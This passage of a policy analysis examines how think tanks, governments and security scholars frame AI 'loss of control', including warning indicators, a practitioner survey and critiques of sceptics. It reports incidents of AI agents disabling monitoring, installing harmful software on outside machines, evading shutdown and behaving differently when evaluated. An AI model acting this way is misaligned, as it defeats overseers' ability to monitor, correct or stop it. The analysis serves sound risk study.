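Intelligence analysts who fear an attack list the signs that would precede one and then watch for them. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applied this method to loss of control of AI. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) call a sign that might appear an "indicator", and documented evidence that it has appeared an "indication".

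The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation, and drift, the gradual loss of alignment after release. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing an objective that worked in training but was not the one intended, like the game-playing program that learned to run to the right. Almost all of the indicators concern misalignment. The scale for how serious the evidence is runs from Level 0, with no indicators anywhere, to Level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work and there is large-scale harm.

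The border battle from the first section would not register on this scale, because neither air-defence network schemes, lies or gathers resources. An analyst using these indicators could report Level 0 while a dozen sites were burning. This isn't a fault in the method, which was designed for another purpose, but a ministry that used it as its only monitor for "loss of control" would not be watching for a flash war.

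A different problem is that the summary of the scale's levels doesn't make clear whether Level 4 requires all four of its criteria or only one, and this affects how the incidents of 2026 are classified. Level 3 requires several incidents in production, meaning real use rather than experiments, with a consistent pattern. The OpenAI agents that launched software with monitoring switched off seem to meet that standard. The Level 4 criteria are widespread incidents, at least three indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm. If one is enough, the case in which 15 outside machines installed Claude Mythos 5's harmful software might qualify, although that happened during a test. If all four are necessary, none of the incidents described so far comes close.

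Their definition is broader than their indicators. They define loss of control as an AI system departing so far from its authorised limits that its operator cannot prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. A badly broken system could meet that definition without having any goal. The Senate bill they cite, introduced in September 2025, is broader still, because its list of scenarios includes AI that "otherwise behaves unpredictably" in ways harmful to humanity.

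A passage by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is the clearest case of evidence for one danger being used as evidence for the other. They note that accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all involved complex systems behaving in ways their operators could not correct in time. They call losing control of such systems "an established engineering challenge", not a speculative one. That is true of these accidents, but none of the machines was pursuing a goal. The accidents show that operators can lose control of a machine they do not fully understand, but not that a machine will scheme, hide its reasoning or resist correction, which is what most of the indicators describe.

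The conclusion doesn't depend on that comparison, because the authors also collect documented cases of AI systems behaving in these ways, including models that evaded shutdown or adjusted their behaviour when they noticed they were being evaluated. The analogy mainly makes the subject sound more familiar to officials who might otherwise treat it as science fiction, a perception the authors say they want to change. They also argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make it a priority. They use that figure as a threshold for concern, but people could easily repeat it as an estimate of the risk.

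### Misalignment in the balance of power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and takes no position on whether or when it will arrive, so the paper is not evidence that misaligned AGI is likely. It lists five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. The third is new military capabilities, and the fourth is "large-scale misalignment or loss of control".

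Listing these separately keeps them from being confused, much as Scharre's chapters do. The "or" in the fourth item is less helpful, since it could join two names for one event or two different events. Most writing about existential risk treats humanity as the victim of misaligned AI. Because of this list's purpose, misalignment appears here as one of the ways Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power, so one of them could in principle benefit from the other's disaster.

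The recommendations fit that perspective. CNAS urges the United States to track how close anyone is to AGI and to put its possible arrival on the agenda in talks with allies and China. Talks with China have become more likely since the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel. CNAS also recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. None of the nine headline recommendations mentions alignment research or tests for misalignment.

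One of these recommendations is hard to reconcile with the fourth mechanism. CNAS advises preparing to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology in case China gets it first. A stolen model would still have any misalignment, and the thieves would probably know less than its makers about how it was trained and what had gone wrong. The recommendation makes good sense if the main danger is a rival's advantage, but if the danger is the system itself, stealing it would bring that danger into the United States.

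### Reading the British call

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on a core principle: "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) published the sentence with four proposed guardrails. Burnham wants to make them the basis of a "Manchester Compact" when Britain chairs the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. Read alone, the sentence could refer to weapons, to runaway software or to the companies that make it. The five questions used earlier help to narrow it down:

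1. *Goals.* The first guardrail is that AI should do "what we want" and that people should be able to spot a failure and intervene. This describes alignment, followed by the ability to correct a system.
2. *Harm when everything works as built.* The announcement doesn't consider this case, which is the usual one in a flash war.
3. *What would restore control.* People would notice the problem and intervene. It makes no mention of a pause between armies or a call between governments.
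4. *Capability.* Burnham's concern is systems that could build their own successors with little or no human involvement, which is far beyond any air-defence network.
5. *Safeguards.* The remaining guardrails ask developers to disclose risks and report incidents, let independent experts check their work, and keep AI out of the hands of bad actors.

The answers suggest concern mainly about losing control of misaligned AI, and secondarily about misuse. The concern about misuse comes from a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools had probably enabled. This report groups that attack with the captured weapon because the software was serving people who meant harm.

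Burnham had a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and it supports this reading more directly than the announcement does. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes the institute's statement that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. This is a strong claim about misalignment. The institute was more careful about the larger danger. In the passage that Burnham read to the committee, it said it believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but remained "highly uncertain". The government's announcement leaves out that uncertainty and describes the world as "approaching a dangerous tipping point".

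The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows how military vocabulary can mislead here. In his question, Liam Byrne MP worried about companies using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". In writing about weapons, the human in the loop approves an attack, but the humans missing from Byrne's scenario are researchers who would approve a change to the next model. Burnham replied that there must be "control at every level", which could include the battlefield, though nothing else he said referred to it. The published guardrails leave that phrase out.

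The British principle also differs from a promise about nuclear launch in how a government could keep it. A president can honour the Biden–Xi statement by not delegating the launch decision to AI. If the institute is right that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that AI will do what people want, Burnham could not keep the British principle by a decision alone.

### Useful coalitions and hidden disagreement

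Shared wording has brought together people who would otherwise have worked separately. The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, held a forum in the US Capitol in September 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter. The federation's account in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) lists misuse, proliferation and loss-of-control scenarios among its subjects. The organisers looked for "no-regrets" actions, which would be worth taking whichever danger proved greater. The institute also paid for a later federation report, *Converging Risks* (2026). Such funding might influence which risks nuclear experts study, though the federation and RAND, which also has philanthropic donors, both state that their conclusions are independent.

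Britain is a better example because the coalition there built an institution. Sunak set up what became the AI Security Institute in 2023, when he was calling loss of control unlikely and the Bletchley signatories were agreeing on general language. Three years later, its scientists were able to write a specific, carefully hedged letter, and a prime minister from a different party acted on it. Burnham credited Sunak for this before the committee. If the governments of 2023 had insisted on first agreeing which danger mattered, they might have created nothing.

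AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes a letter in which Darren Jones, a former minister, called for a new treaty. He wrote that the debate ranges from the end of humanity to "marketing hype" and that governments must step in "either way". This argument works for measures that help whichever view is right. Independent testing is probably one, since it would expose exaggerated claims as well as dangerous models.

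It works less well once a measure has drawbacks and helps with only one danger. Someone who signed the extinction statement out of fear of nuclear accidents would have little reason to support a halt in training language models. A supporter of the halt might see a treaty on autonomous weapons as a distraction. Each could feel misled by the other, even though both had signed in good faith.

The 2023 agreement at Bletchley may have been thin. Britain and the United States both signed it, but both declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. They objected to the Paris declaration's approach to regulation, governance and national security, and neither complained that "control" had two meanings. The episode therefore shows only that broad wording doesn't bind governments for long.

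A better reason for concern is that a government could count a step against one danger as progress on the other. Brundage comes close to doing this with norms on the use of force, though he calls them only early steps. A minister with less time might conclude that a promise about nuclear launch, or an institute for testing language models, had dealt with loss of control.

Incident reporting may be the measure the two groups agree on most. In 2018 Danzig wanted rivals to agree on reporting systems, and Burnham wants developers to report incidents quickly. The drafters of a Manchester Compact would have to decide what counts as an incident. An AI agent that removes its own monitor presumably would. An automated battery that shoots down a stray drone, as designed, would count only if their definition also covered the risk of military escalation.

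## What security writers rejected when they dismissed AI catastrophe

Some security writers tell readers not to worry about AI escaping human control. A few think it cannot happen. Others think it matters less than existing dangers, or chose to write about something else. Treating them all as if they thought it impossible makes the case against loss of control to misaligned AI look stronger than it is.

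### Machines that only imitate judgement

Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics in Canberra, and Steven Miller, who directs Harvard's International Security Program, edited a collection of articles on AI and decisions to go to war. In their introduction, Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, write that the danger is not AI systems that "escape human control and threaten our collective existence". They fear that leaders will cede important decisions to systems that merely seem to think. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

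1. A language model predicts which symbol is likely to come next. It does not seek the truth, deliberate or reflect.
2. Its answers read as though it did, so people credit it with judgement.
3. People already tend to accept what computers tell them.
4. Leaders may therefore let such systems act for them in a crisis, or follow their advice without question.
5. The danger is therefore ceded responsibility, not escape.

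The fourth step follows from the first three, and the false report about the Chinese ship shows how something like it could happen. The fifth does not follow, because none of the earlier steps concerns what a system does when people try to stop it. To reach the fifth step, Erskine and Miller need the further premise that a system without understanding cannot pursue an unintended goal against people's wishes. They do not defend that premise, and it is doubtful. A model can predict symbols that are computer commands, and other software can carry them out. Claude Mythos 5, a language model, got into outside systems, and whether it understood what it was doing made no difference to their owners.

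The first step also omits that developers, after training a model to predict text, go on to reward it for completing tasks. The argument from misalignment starts with that later training.

Erskine and Miller add that a model that produces a falsehood is not making a mistake, because it is doing exactly what its makers designed it to do. If they are right, the model's objective differs from what its users want, which is a mild case of misalignment. They use the word "misalignment" for something different, the gap between how human a system seems and what it can do.

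Jon Lindsay, who studies military technology at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the whole idea of AGI. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he puts the chance that it will appear in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". His main reason comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". Lindsay argues that judgement in war depends on goals, values and commitments, which a machine cannot have because it has nothing at stake. He concludes that machines can take over the observing and much of the shooting, but people still make the judgements that guide both. In his view, stories about an uncontrollable superintelligence are based on a misunderstanding of what intelligence is.

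This is a good reason to keep people in charge of wars, but it offers little reassurance about misaligned systems, because the people who fear them don't expect them to care. The ministry's planner, which stripped fuel from units nobody was measuring, was dangerous partly because it did not care about those units.

Lindsay also sets a high bar for AGI, defining it as a single system that exceeds people in every kind of thinking. A misaligned system would need to beat its guards only at a few things, such as breaking into networks and hiding its tracks. Even if his near-zero estimate for 2041 were right, it wouldn't rule out a loss of control, and the speed of progress since he wrote makes that estimate hard to defend.

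Lindsay also argues that writers on AGI contradict themselves, and that anything follows from a contradiction. His examples come from Henry Kissinger's last book, which predicts both that leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence and that machines will kill with great precision. But both predictions could come true, because a precise missile can hit a building that a false report named as the target. His other argument is that technology companies and defence contractors profit from fear of AGI. That is a reason to check their claims, which Lindsay rightly says is often hard for outsiders to do, but it does not show that the claims are false.

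### Leaders who would never hand over the launch

The most confident dismissal is about nuclear weapons. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a commentary that AI Frontiers published in June, argues that researchers have fixed on the wrong threat. Peter W. Singer writes about war and technology, and his biography claims that no author has more books on the US military's professional reading lists. His starting point is the King's College study, whose figure of 95% nuclear use he repeats without explaining that it counts games, not decisions. Scenarios like that one, he objects, need a leader who either asks an AI whether to launch or has already given it the decision. He offers four kinds of reason why no leader would:

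- *Technical.* The system would have to withstand an enemy who manipulates its inputs, and nobody has data on fighting a nuclear war with which to train it.
- *Legal.* Section 1638 of the American defence act and the Biden–Xi statement both stand in the way.
- *Political.* Leaders do not lack confidence in their own judgement. Voters would punish one who proposed the idea, and China reserves the authority to launch for a single man.
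- *Military.* Armies want AI for finding targets that move, as in the war with Iran, where American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. Nuclear targets are mostly large, and planners choose them in advance.

Singer concludes that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to AI, now or later, and therefore that AI will not start a nuclear war.

The first conclusion is well supported, although some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese army, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. But these were published requests, and an army is unlikely to advertise for help with nuclear command. The point about leaders' self-confidence applies only while leaders are alive to make the decision, and the Soviet Union designed Perimeter for use after its leaders were dead. A president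 also can't choose to ignore AI advice that looks like an ordinary intelligence report. Singer would probably accept this last point, since he lists miscalculation among the risks he takes seriously.

He also thinks authoritarian rulers would be the least willing to delegate. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that such rulers might welcome algorithms in nuclear command because fewer people would then stand between the ruler and the launch. The two views are compatible, since an autocrat could keep the decision and automate everything after it, removing the officers who might have refused.

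The second conclusion depends on a premise Singer does not state, that AI can start a nuclear war only if a government lets it decide. All four of his reasons could be true and a misaligned system could still alter warning data without anybody's permission. Laws and leaders' pride limit what people hand over to AI, so they would not stop such a system. His technical reason may even count against his conclusion, because if an enemy can fool military AI by tampering with its inputs, a misaligned system might do so too.

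Singer doesn't claim to have answered this worry, and he does not discuss misaligned systems. But he calls the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons "an essential element" in the wider study of AI's existential risks, a field that he says has received billions of dollars. Some people work on both subjects. Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, introduced a guest who chairs the committee behind the Doomsday Clock and founded an existential-risk laboratory at the University of Chicago. But the argument from misalignment does not depend on anyone delegating a launch to AI, so it would be unaffected if Singer were right about every government.

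His discussion of arms races comes closer to the subject. He allows that a leading AI could "conceivably become infinitely better than its competition, forever", and argues that fear of this makes states feel less secure. But he treats such a system only as something one state might win, and never asks whether that state could control it.

### Fears that crowd out other fears

Erskine and Miller's second argument is about priorities. Policymakers and scholars have limited attention, and the prospect of AGI absorbs a good deal of it. They argue that this attention should move to existing systems, which already pose dangers that people could reduce. This argument could be sound even if misaligned AI were a real threat.

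The argument depends on whether fear of AGI really displaces concern about present dangers, and Erskine and Miller's own account gives some reason to doubt that it does. They explain at length why international rules neglect the use of AI in decisions to go to war: diplomats concentrate on weapons, planning software looks harmless and has civilian uses, the deliberations are secret, and governments guard their freedom to wage war. Fear of AGI is not among the reasons they give. They also report that in December 2024, a year and a half after the extinction statement, the UN General Assembly asked for views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons, so concern about present dangers was growing while talk of extinction was most prominent.

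They also concede that their own prediction about AI in war rooms "remains speculative", and they worry that policymakers will overlook it because they fail to imagine it. People who fear misaligned AI make the same complaint about their own subject.

Erskine and Miller do accept one existential threat from today's AI: it could contribute to a nuclear war. AI could make the decision to launch, inform it, or alter the balance of forces so that striking first looks attractive or necessary. They think governments have ruled out letting AI make the decision. Where AI informs it, they point out that the phrase "human in the loop" hides the possibility of more than one loop. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, some of which barely cooperate, and each may build its own AI tools. In a crisis the president could receive several machine-made assessments that disagree, or one bland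 compromise that conceals the disagreement. This is a convincing account of how operational loss of control might reach the highest level, and it shows that nuclear weapons are one route to catastrophe. But their only argument that AI escaping control is not another route is still the one about what language models are.

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, whom the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced as security experts, made a related objection in their February 2024 essay there, *Today's AI Threat*. They argue that the extinction statement, by placing AI beside nuclear war, encourages people to picture sudden and total destruction, and that this kind of all-or-nothing thinking helped to drive the nuclear arms race. They say AI is already doing harm of another sort, through disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that weaken people's shared sense of reality.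 They therefore prefer to compare it with nuclear winter, the long cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. The effects of that cooling would spread through the world's systems in uncertain ways.

These writers reject the idea that the harm would come quickly and simply. The statement made no claim about speed, so their criticism applies more to how people read it than to the statement itself. The new comparison to nuclear winter does not imply that AI is safer, because a nuclear winter could kill more people than the explosions. The comparison fits passive loss of control, but it would also fit a misaligned system that hid what it was doing for months. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack remark that commentators are bracing for "the rise of the machine overlords" while "artificial un-intelligence" does the damage. They mock the fear of misaligned AI without giving a reason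 against it.

### Whether the fear has lowered military standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute make a more serious charge, that fear of catastrophe has made military AI less safe. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and pioneered risk analysis. Starr held that engineers should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he suggested a limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life.

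They start from the principle that a dangerous system should have to meet a limit of this kind, set by public institutions for a particular use. Nobody has set one for AI. Companies and AI-safety organisations instead use their own tests of a model's general abilities or alignment, and have justified this by pointing to a race with China and to "speculative 'existential' risks". These tests do not show that a model is fit for a particular military task, so armed forces that rely on them will field systems that older standards would have kept out.

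Most of this is persuasive. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and a model's score on a set of puzzles is little evidence of whether it can choose targets lawfully. Khlaaf and Myers West are also right that alignment and safety are different. Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, whereas safety engineering concerns its effects on the people and things around it. A targeting system that shared its commanders' goals exactly could still kill the wrong people if its data were out of date.

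Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is weak on why safety standards are slipping. They blame both the race with China and fear of existential risk, but nearly all their evidence concerns the race. They quote a speech in which JD Vance, the American vice-president, said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and they take it to show that talk of alignment has emptied the word "safety" of meaning. But Vance was dismissing worries about AI. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 also put speed first, accepting imperfect alignment. Both episodes support the claim that standards are slipping, but neither suggests that fear of misaligned AI is the reason.

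The charge is partly true of particular people. Anthropic warns about the dangers of advanced AI and also supplies it to American defence agencies. Khlaaf and Myers West cite a newspaper article by its chief executive among the arguments for racing ahead of China, along with one by Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt. The second article is an odd choice, at least judging by the longer paper they wrote with Alexandr Wang. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that destabilising advances in AI could raise the odds of war between great powers, which hardly supports deploying AI faster.

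Khlaaf and Myers West use the phrase "loss of human control" in the operational sense. They describe attackers exploiting weaknesses in a commercial model and pushing a military system towards imprecise and unlawful targeting. They conclude that military AI brings "existential risks that are very real and present". Like Erskine and Miller, they dismiss one catastrophe as speculative and warn of another in much the same words.

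Their standards would also be useful against the danger they dismiss. One table they reproduce grades safety functions by how often the functions fail when needed. The top grade allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands, and the bottom grade allows up to one in ten. In Anthropic's replays of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, a fresh reminder to attack only the named targets worked 90% of the time, and an older one worked 40% of the time. As a safety function, the fresh reminder would barely meet the bottom grade, and the older one would not qualify. The comparison is rough, because a replay is not a sample of real use. Still, an engineer who applied the table would reject such reminders as a safeguard, whatever they thought about whether machines have goals.

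### Leaving a subject out

Horowitz limits his 2026 article to algorithms that complete a specific task. He excludes AGI, which he defines as AI that can follow broad instructions and design its own subsidiary algorithms. He says he is specific because people keep changing the definition of AI. They once said that a computer able to win at chess would be intelligent, but when one won, they called it programming. Horowitz is familiar with work on AGI, since he co-edited the AGI papers by Kreps and colleagues. He and Lauren Kahn also published an essay in 2025 called "The Cost of the AGI Delusion", so he may well be sceptical about AGI. But the 2026 article cites that essay only on the shifting definition, and the article's theory about nuclear-armed states' confidence in their second-strike forces doesn't depend on whether AGI is possible.

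His distinction between AGI and other AI has since become less clear. Coding agents now take loosely worded requests and write their own programs to meet them, which comes close to his description of AGI. A reader who applies his conclusions to "AI" in general will therefore apply them to systems he meant to exclude.

Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, similarly limits *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) to existing technology, though she thinks many of her points could apply to later systems. She considers the strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues, in which great powers would deter one another from building superintelligence with the threat of "mutually assured AI malfunction". She questions whether this threat could work, since no state can say exactly which sign would show that a rival was about to succeed. She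 takes no position on whether the superintelligence would obey the state that built it.

| | Argues against the misaligned-AI danger itself? | Leaves it out of scope? | Uses one danger to dismiss the other? | Calls the fear a distraction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erskine and Miller | Yes, from what language models are | Yes, in their introduction | Nearly | Yes |
| Lindsay | Yes, from what computers lack | No | No | Yes |
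| Khlaaf and Myers West | Briefly, as speculative | No | No | Yes, and a harmful one |
| Singer | No, only against delegated launch | Not explicitly | Only if a reader extends his argument | Yes |
| Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack | No, only against a comparison | No | No | Yes |
| Horowitz | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lonergan | No | Yes | No | No |

Three of the seven texts offer some argument against the danger itself, and three leave it out of scope. Erskine and Miller do both. James Fearon, who declined to give a view on misaligned AGI in 2025, would be a fourth in the second group. None of these writers fully argues that misaligned systems are harmless because of how military escalation works. Erskine and Miller come closest when they move from evidence that people trust machines too much to the claim that escape is not the danger. Singer's headline encourages readers to make a similar leap.

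The most common complaint, made in five of the seven texts, is that fear of AI catastrophe distracts from something else. This does not reject the danger itself, because a real danger can also be a distraction. None of the five measured whether the fear does distract. Seven texts are also too few to show how common dismissal is among security writers as a whole, and I would expect any search for dismissals to turn up most of them.

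### Replies, and the case for the dismissals

One reply to the sceptics is that their doubts reflected what AI could not yet do. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, says that several years ago few people even in Silicon Valley took AGI seriously as a security threat. Early language models made huge errors of logic, a garbled AI video of Will Smith eating spaghetti became a joke, and strategists could laugh at the futurists. Khlaaf and Myers West wrote in April 2025 that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the range of their training data. Their claim still describes many battlefield failures, but it fits less well with models that later improvised for hours inside the systems of unfamiliar companies.

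Another reply is that people can correct a system only while they still control it, so evidence strong enough to convince everybody might come too late to use. Taken alone, this reasoning would justify spending money on any imaginable catastrophe, so it needs some evidence that the danger is real. The incidents of 2026 provide modest evidence, though none shows a model resisting people for months.

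The best defence of the dismissals is that the writers were answering other questions, and mostly answered them well. Erskine and Miller wanted to know what governments should do about AI that advises leaders on going to war. Contributors to their collection propose training officials, challenging groupthink and creating an oversight body whose members would take responsibility for decisions that AI had shaped. These measures would be sensible even if no machine ever acquired a goal. In January 2026, before the worst of the year's incidents had come to light, a section on runaway systems would have added speculation and probably changed none of the advice.

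Singer's recommendation holds up even better than his headline. He wants arms control to concentrate on weapons that shorten the time leaders have to think, instead of on promises to keep AI out of the launch decision. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of nuclear attack and choose a response. Boost-glide missiles, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut that to less than ten. Someone who fears misaligned AI can fully support his recommendation, because extra minutes help an officer whether the false alarm comes from sunlight on clouds or from an AI system that has tampered with the data.

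The defence weakens when a government has to decide which models to buy and what to connect them to. Erskine and Miller report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all agreed in late 2024 to make their models available for American defence work, and that the Pentagon has since put Google's Gemini on its own platform. An official who read only their article would learn to be wary of a model's advice, but would also need to know what the model might do with its passwords and network access during a long task. The Claude incidents suggest that a model can misuse them. Khlaaf and Myers West call for testing models for each specific use, and these tests could reveal such behaviour if they run long enough for a model to meet an obstacle and look for a way round it.

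## What a survey of security professionals can and cannot show

Published articles are a poor guide to how many security professionals fear either danger, because people with ordinary views seldom write them. A survey can reach those people. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the think tank behind the warning indicators, ran the most relevant survey in 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports the answers of 111 American practitioners.

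### Who answered and who paid

IST sent 350 invitations, first through its professional networks and then to people whom participants suggested. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed the questionnaire, 16 of them in an interview. IST offered each an honorarium of $150. About 87% had worked for the US government, and the group included former under secretaries and retired generals. About 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form, so the survey mostly shows the views of security professionals who had already worked on AI.

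The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, funded the survey and partnered on it with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. Some results would also be awkward for a campaign about extinction, since most respondents put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct within 50 years below 1%. But a funder can also influence which questions seem worth asking. Before anyone had answered the survey, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute had already tied loss of control to AGI, speaking in IST's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* of "loss-of-control scenarios as we move toward AGI and beyond".

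### Results on each danger

| Subject | Result | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Military decisions speeding up beyond human command | 62% ranked it among the top three military risks, more than any other | Operational |
| Tension between the United States and China | 54% expect AI to raise the risk of escalation, 7% to reduce it | Mostly operational |
| AI in nuclear weapons systems (42 people answered) | 62% put faulty recommendations in their top three risks, and 62% automation bias under time pressure | Operational |
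| Decisions to use nuclear weapons | 96% want people to make them | Either |
| Nuclear command and control | 89% oppose autonomous control by AI | Either |
| People gradually ceding agency to AI | 39% ranked it among the top three threats | Passive loss of control |
| Regaining control of an AI system that exceeds its scope in cyberspace (42 people answered) | Nobody was highly confident, and 28% were somewhat confident | Misaligned-AI, or a malfunction |
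| AI operating outside human control within ten years | The median estimate was 33% | Unclear |
| An AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% put the chance at 10% or higher | Any, including misuse |

The clearest results concern the operational danger. In written comments, the nuclear group said it most feared an accidental war, and one person described "the launch of a nuclear weapon from errant data". Fewer commenters raised misalignment, and several of them pictured oversight slowly eroding rather than a system breaking out.

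The 96% result does not show which danger people had in mind. Respondents may have wanted an officer to check for false alarms or wanted to keep misaligned models away from the weapons. They may also have feared neither and believed that a human being should answer for such a decision. Only 56% wanted to rule out lethal force without human authorisation, so fewer objected to autonomy in general. If the same people answered both questions, at least 40% insisted on a human decision for nuclear weapons but did not support the wider ban.

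### What "outside human control" could mean

The exact wording of the survey questions matters, but the report from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) paraphrases them and does not reprint the questionnaire. In the report, the main question on control is about the probability that "AI operates outside human control within ten years". IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), gives a longer version, about AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it".

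In the short version of the question, "outside human control" could mean unsupervised. Some ships' defences already shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for an officer, so a respondent who read the phrase that way could answer 100%. It could also mean uncontrollable, like the ministry's planner, which might lead a respondent to answer 5%. Someone worried only about the border battle could honestly choose any number in between.

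The five reading questions from earlier don't help much, because the short version mentions no goal, remedy or safeguard. The best clue is the context, which makes the misaligned-AI reading more likely. IST's report puts this question next to forecasts of AGI, and the questionnaire dealt with warfare in a later section.

The longer wording excludes systems that are merely unsupervised. It also excludes most flash wars, since governments can regain control once the fighting stops. But it still covers an army that has become too dependent on its AI to switch it off. So a respondent worried only about escalation could have given the same answer as one worried about misaligned systems, although the longer wording fits escalation less well than the short one.

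IST does not use the phrase consistently either. In the press release, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, refers to the summer's cybersecurity incidents as "involving loss of control of frontier models", although people could still stop those models. By that standard, events answered the survey's ten-year question within weeks of the survey closing. The definition Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used in February for their warning indicators would have been clearer, though it too covers machines that are merely broken.

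The answers clustered towards both ends, and the middle half ran from 15% to 75%. We would expect this pattern if people were answering two different questions. Suppose 56 respondents thought of uncontrollable systems and answered 15%, while 55 thought of unsupervised ones and answered 75%. The median would be 15%, but it would jump to 75% if one person in the first group switched to the other reading. Real disagreement about a single question could produce the same spread, and we cannot tell from the published figures which explanation is correct.

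### How the results changed in the retelling

Respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI would escape control within ten years was 33%. The press release wrongly says that 33% of respondents "expected" this. The share who thought it more likely than not must lie between about 25% and 50%, because a quarter of the answers were 75% or higher and half were 33% or lower. The median also doesn't support Tkeshelashvili's statement at the launch event, recorded by Mauro (2026) in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control.

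DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, reports the numbers more accurately, since 87% did give a probability of at least 10%. But the full headline replaces "outside human control" with "lose control", which sounds more final.

The most misleading change concerns catastrophe. Tkeshelashvili told the launch event that over half of respondents put the risk of "humans losing control over AI and causing a potential catastrophe" at or above the level they accept. The report describes the question as covering any AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people, whether or not humans lose control of AI. Respondents could have been thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a pathogen, and many probably were, since 72% ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries among the top three threats.

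The "over half" also comes from only the 56 people who gave both an estimate of the risk and a limit on what society should accept. Of these, 25 chose a higher range for the risk than for the limit, nine chose the same range and 22 chose a lower one. The 25 and the nine together make up 61% of the 56, but 31% of all 111 respondents. The nine may not belong in that count, because someone who thinks the risk is 1% and would accept 4% could choose the same range for both. Only 45% of the 56 clearly put the risk above their own limit.

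### The margin of error

For a random sample, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share giving a particular answer and *n* is the number of people surveyed. If a pollster drew many random samples and put this margin around each result, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share. For *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 111, the margin is 9.3 percentage points either way.

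| Result | People | Margin if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|
| A share near 50% | 111 | 9 points |
| 96% on nuclear decisions | 111 | 4 points |
| 61% on catastrophe | 56 | 13 points |
| 62% on nuclear automation bias | 42 | 15 points |

The 96% row assumes that everyone answered that question. Even if the sample were random, a result of 61% could reflect a true share between 48% and 74%, so it would not establish a majority.

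The formula is valid only for random samples, and this sample was not random. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that it probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. The 239 people who were invited but did not complete the survey may also have different views from those who did. If half of them would have put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10% or more, the share of all invitees giving that estimate would be about 62%, compared with 87% of those who completed the survey.

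People sometimes decline a survey because of its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to an earlier survey on the future of AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he refused after reading the questions because he thought they assumed the viewpoint of people who expect doom. Nobody has reported such refusals among IST's invitees, and the payment may have attracted some who were less interested in the subject.

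The 96% result would hold up even with considerable nonresponse bias. Support for human decisions on nuclear use would fall below half of everyone invited only if fewer than about 28% of those who did not take part favoured such decisions, which is hard to believe of security professionals. Support in the 61% result could more easily fall below half.

### What international relations scholars have been asked

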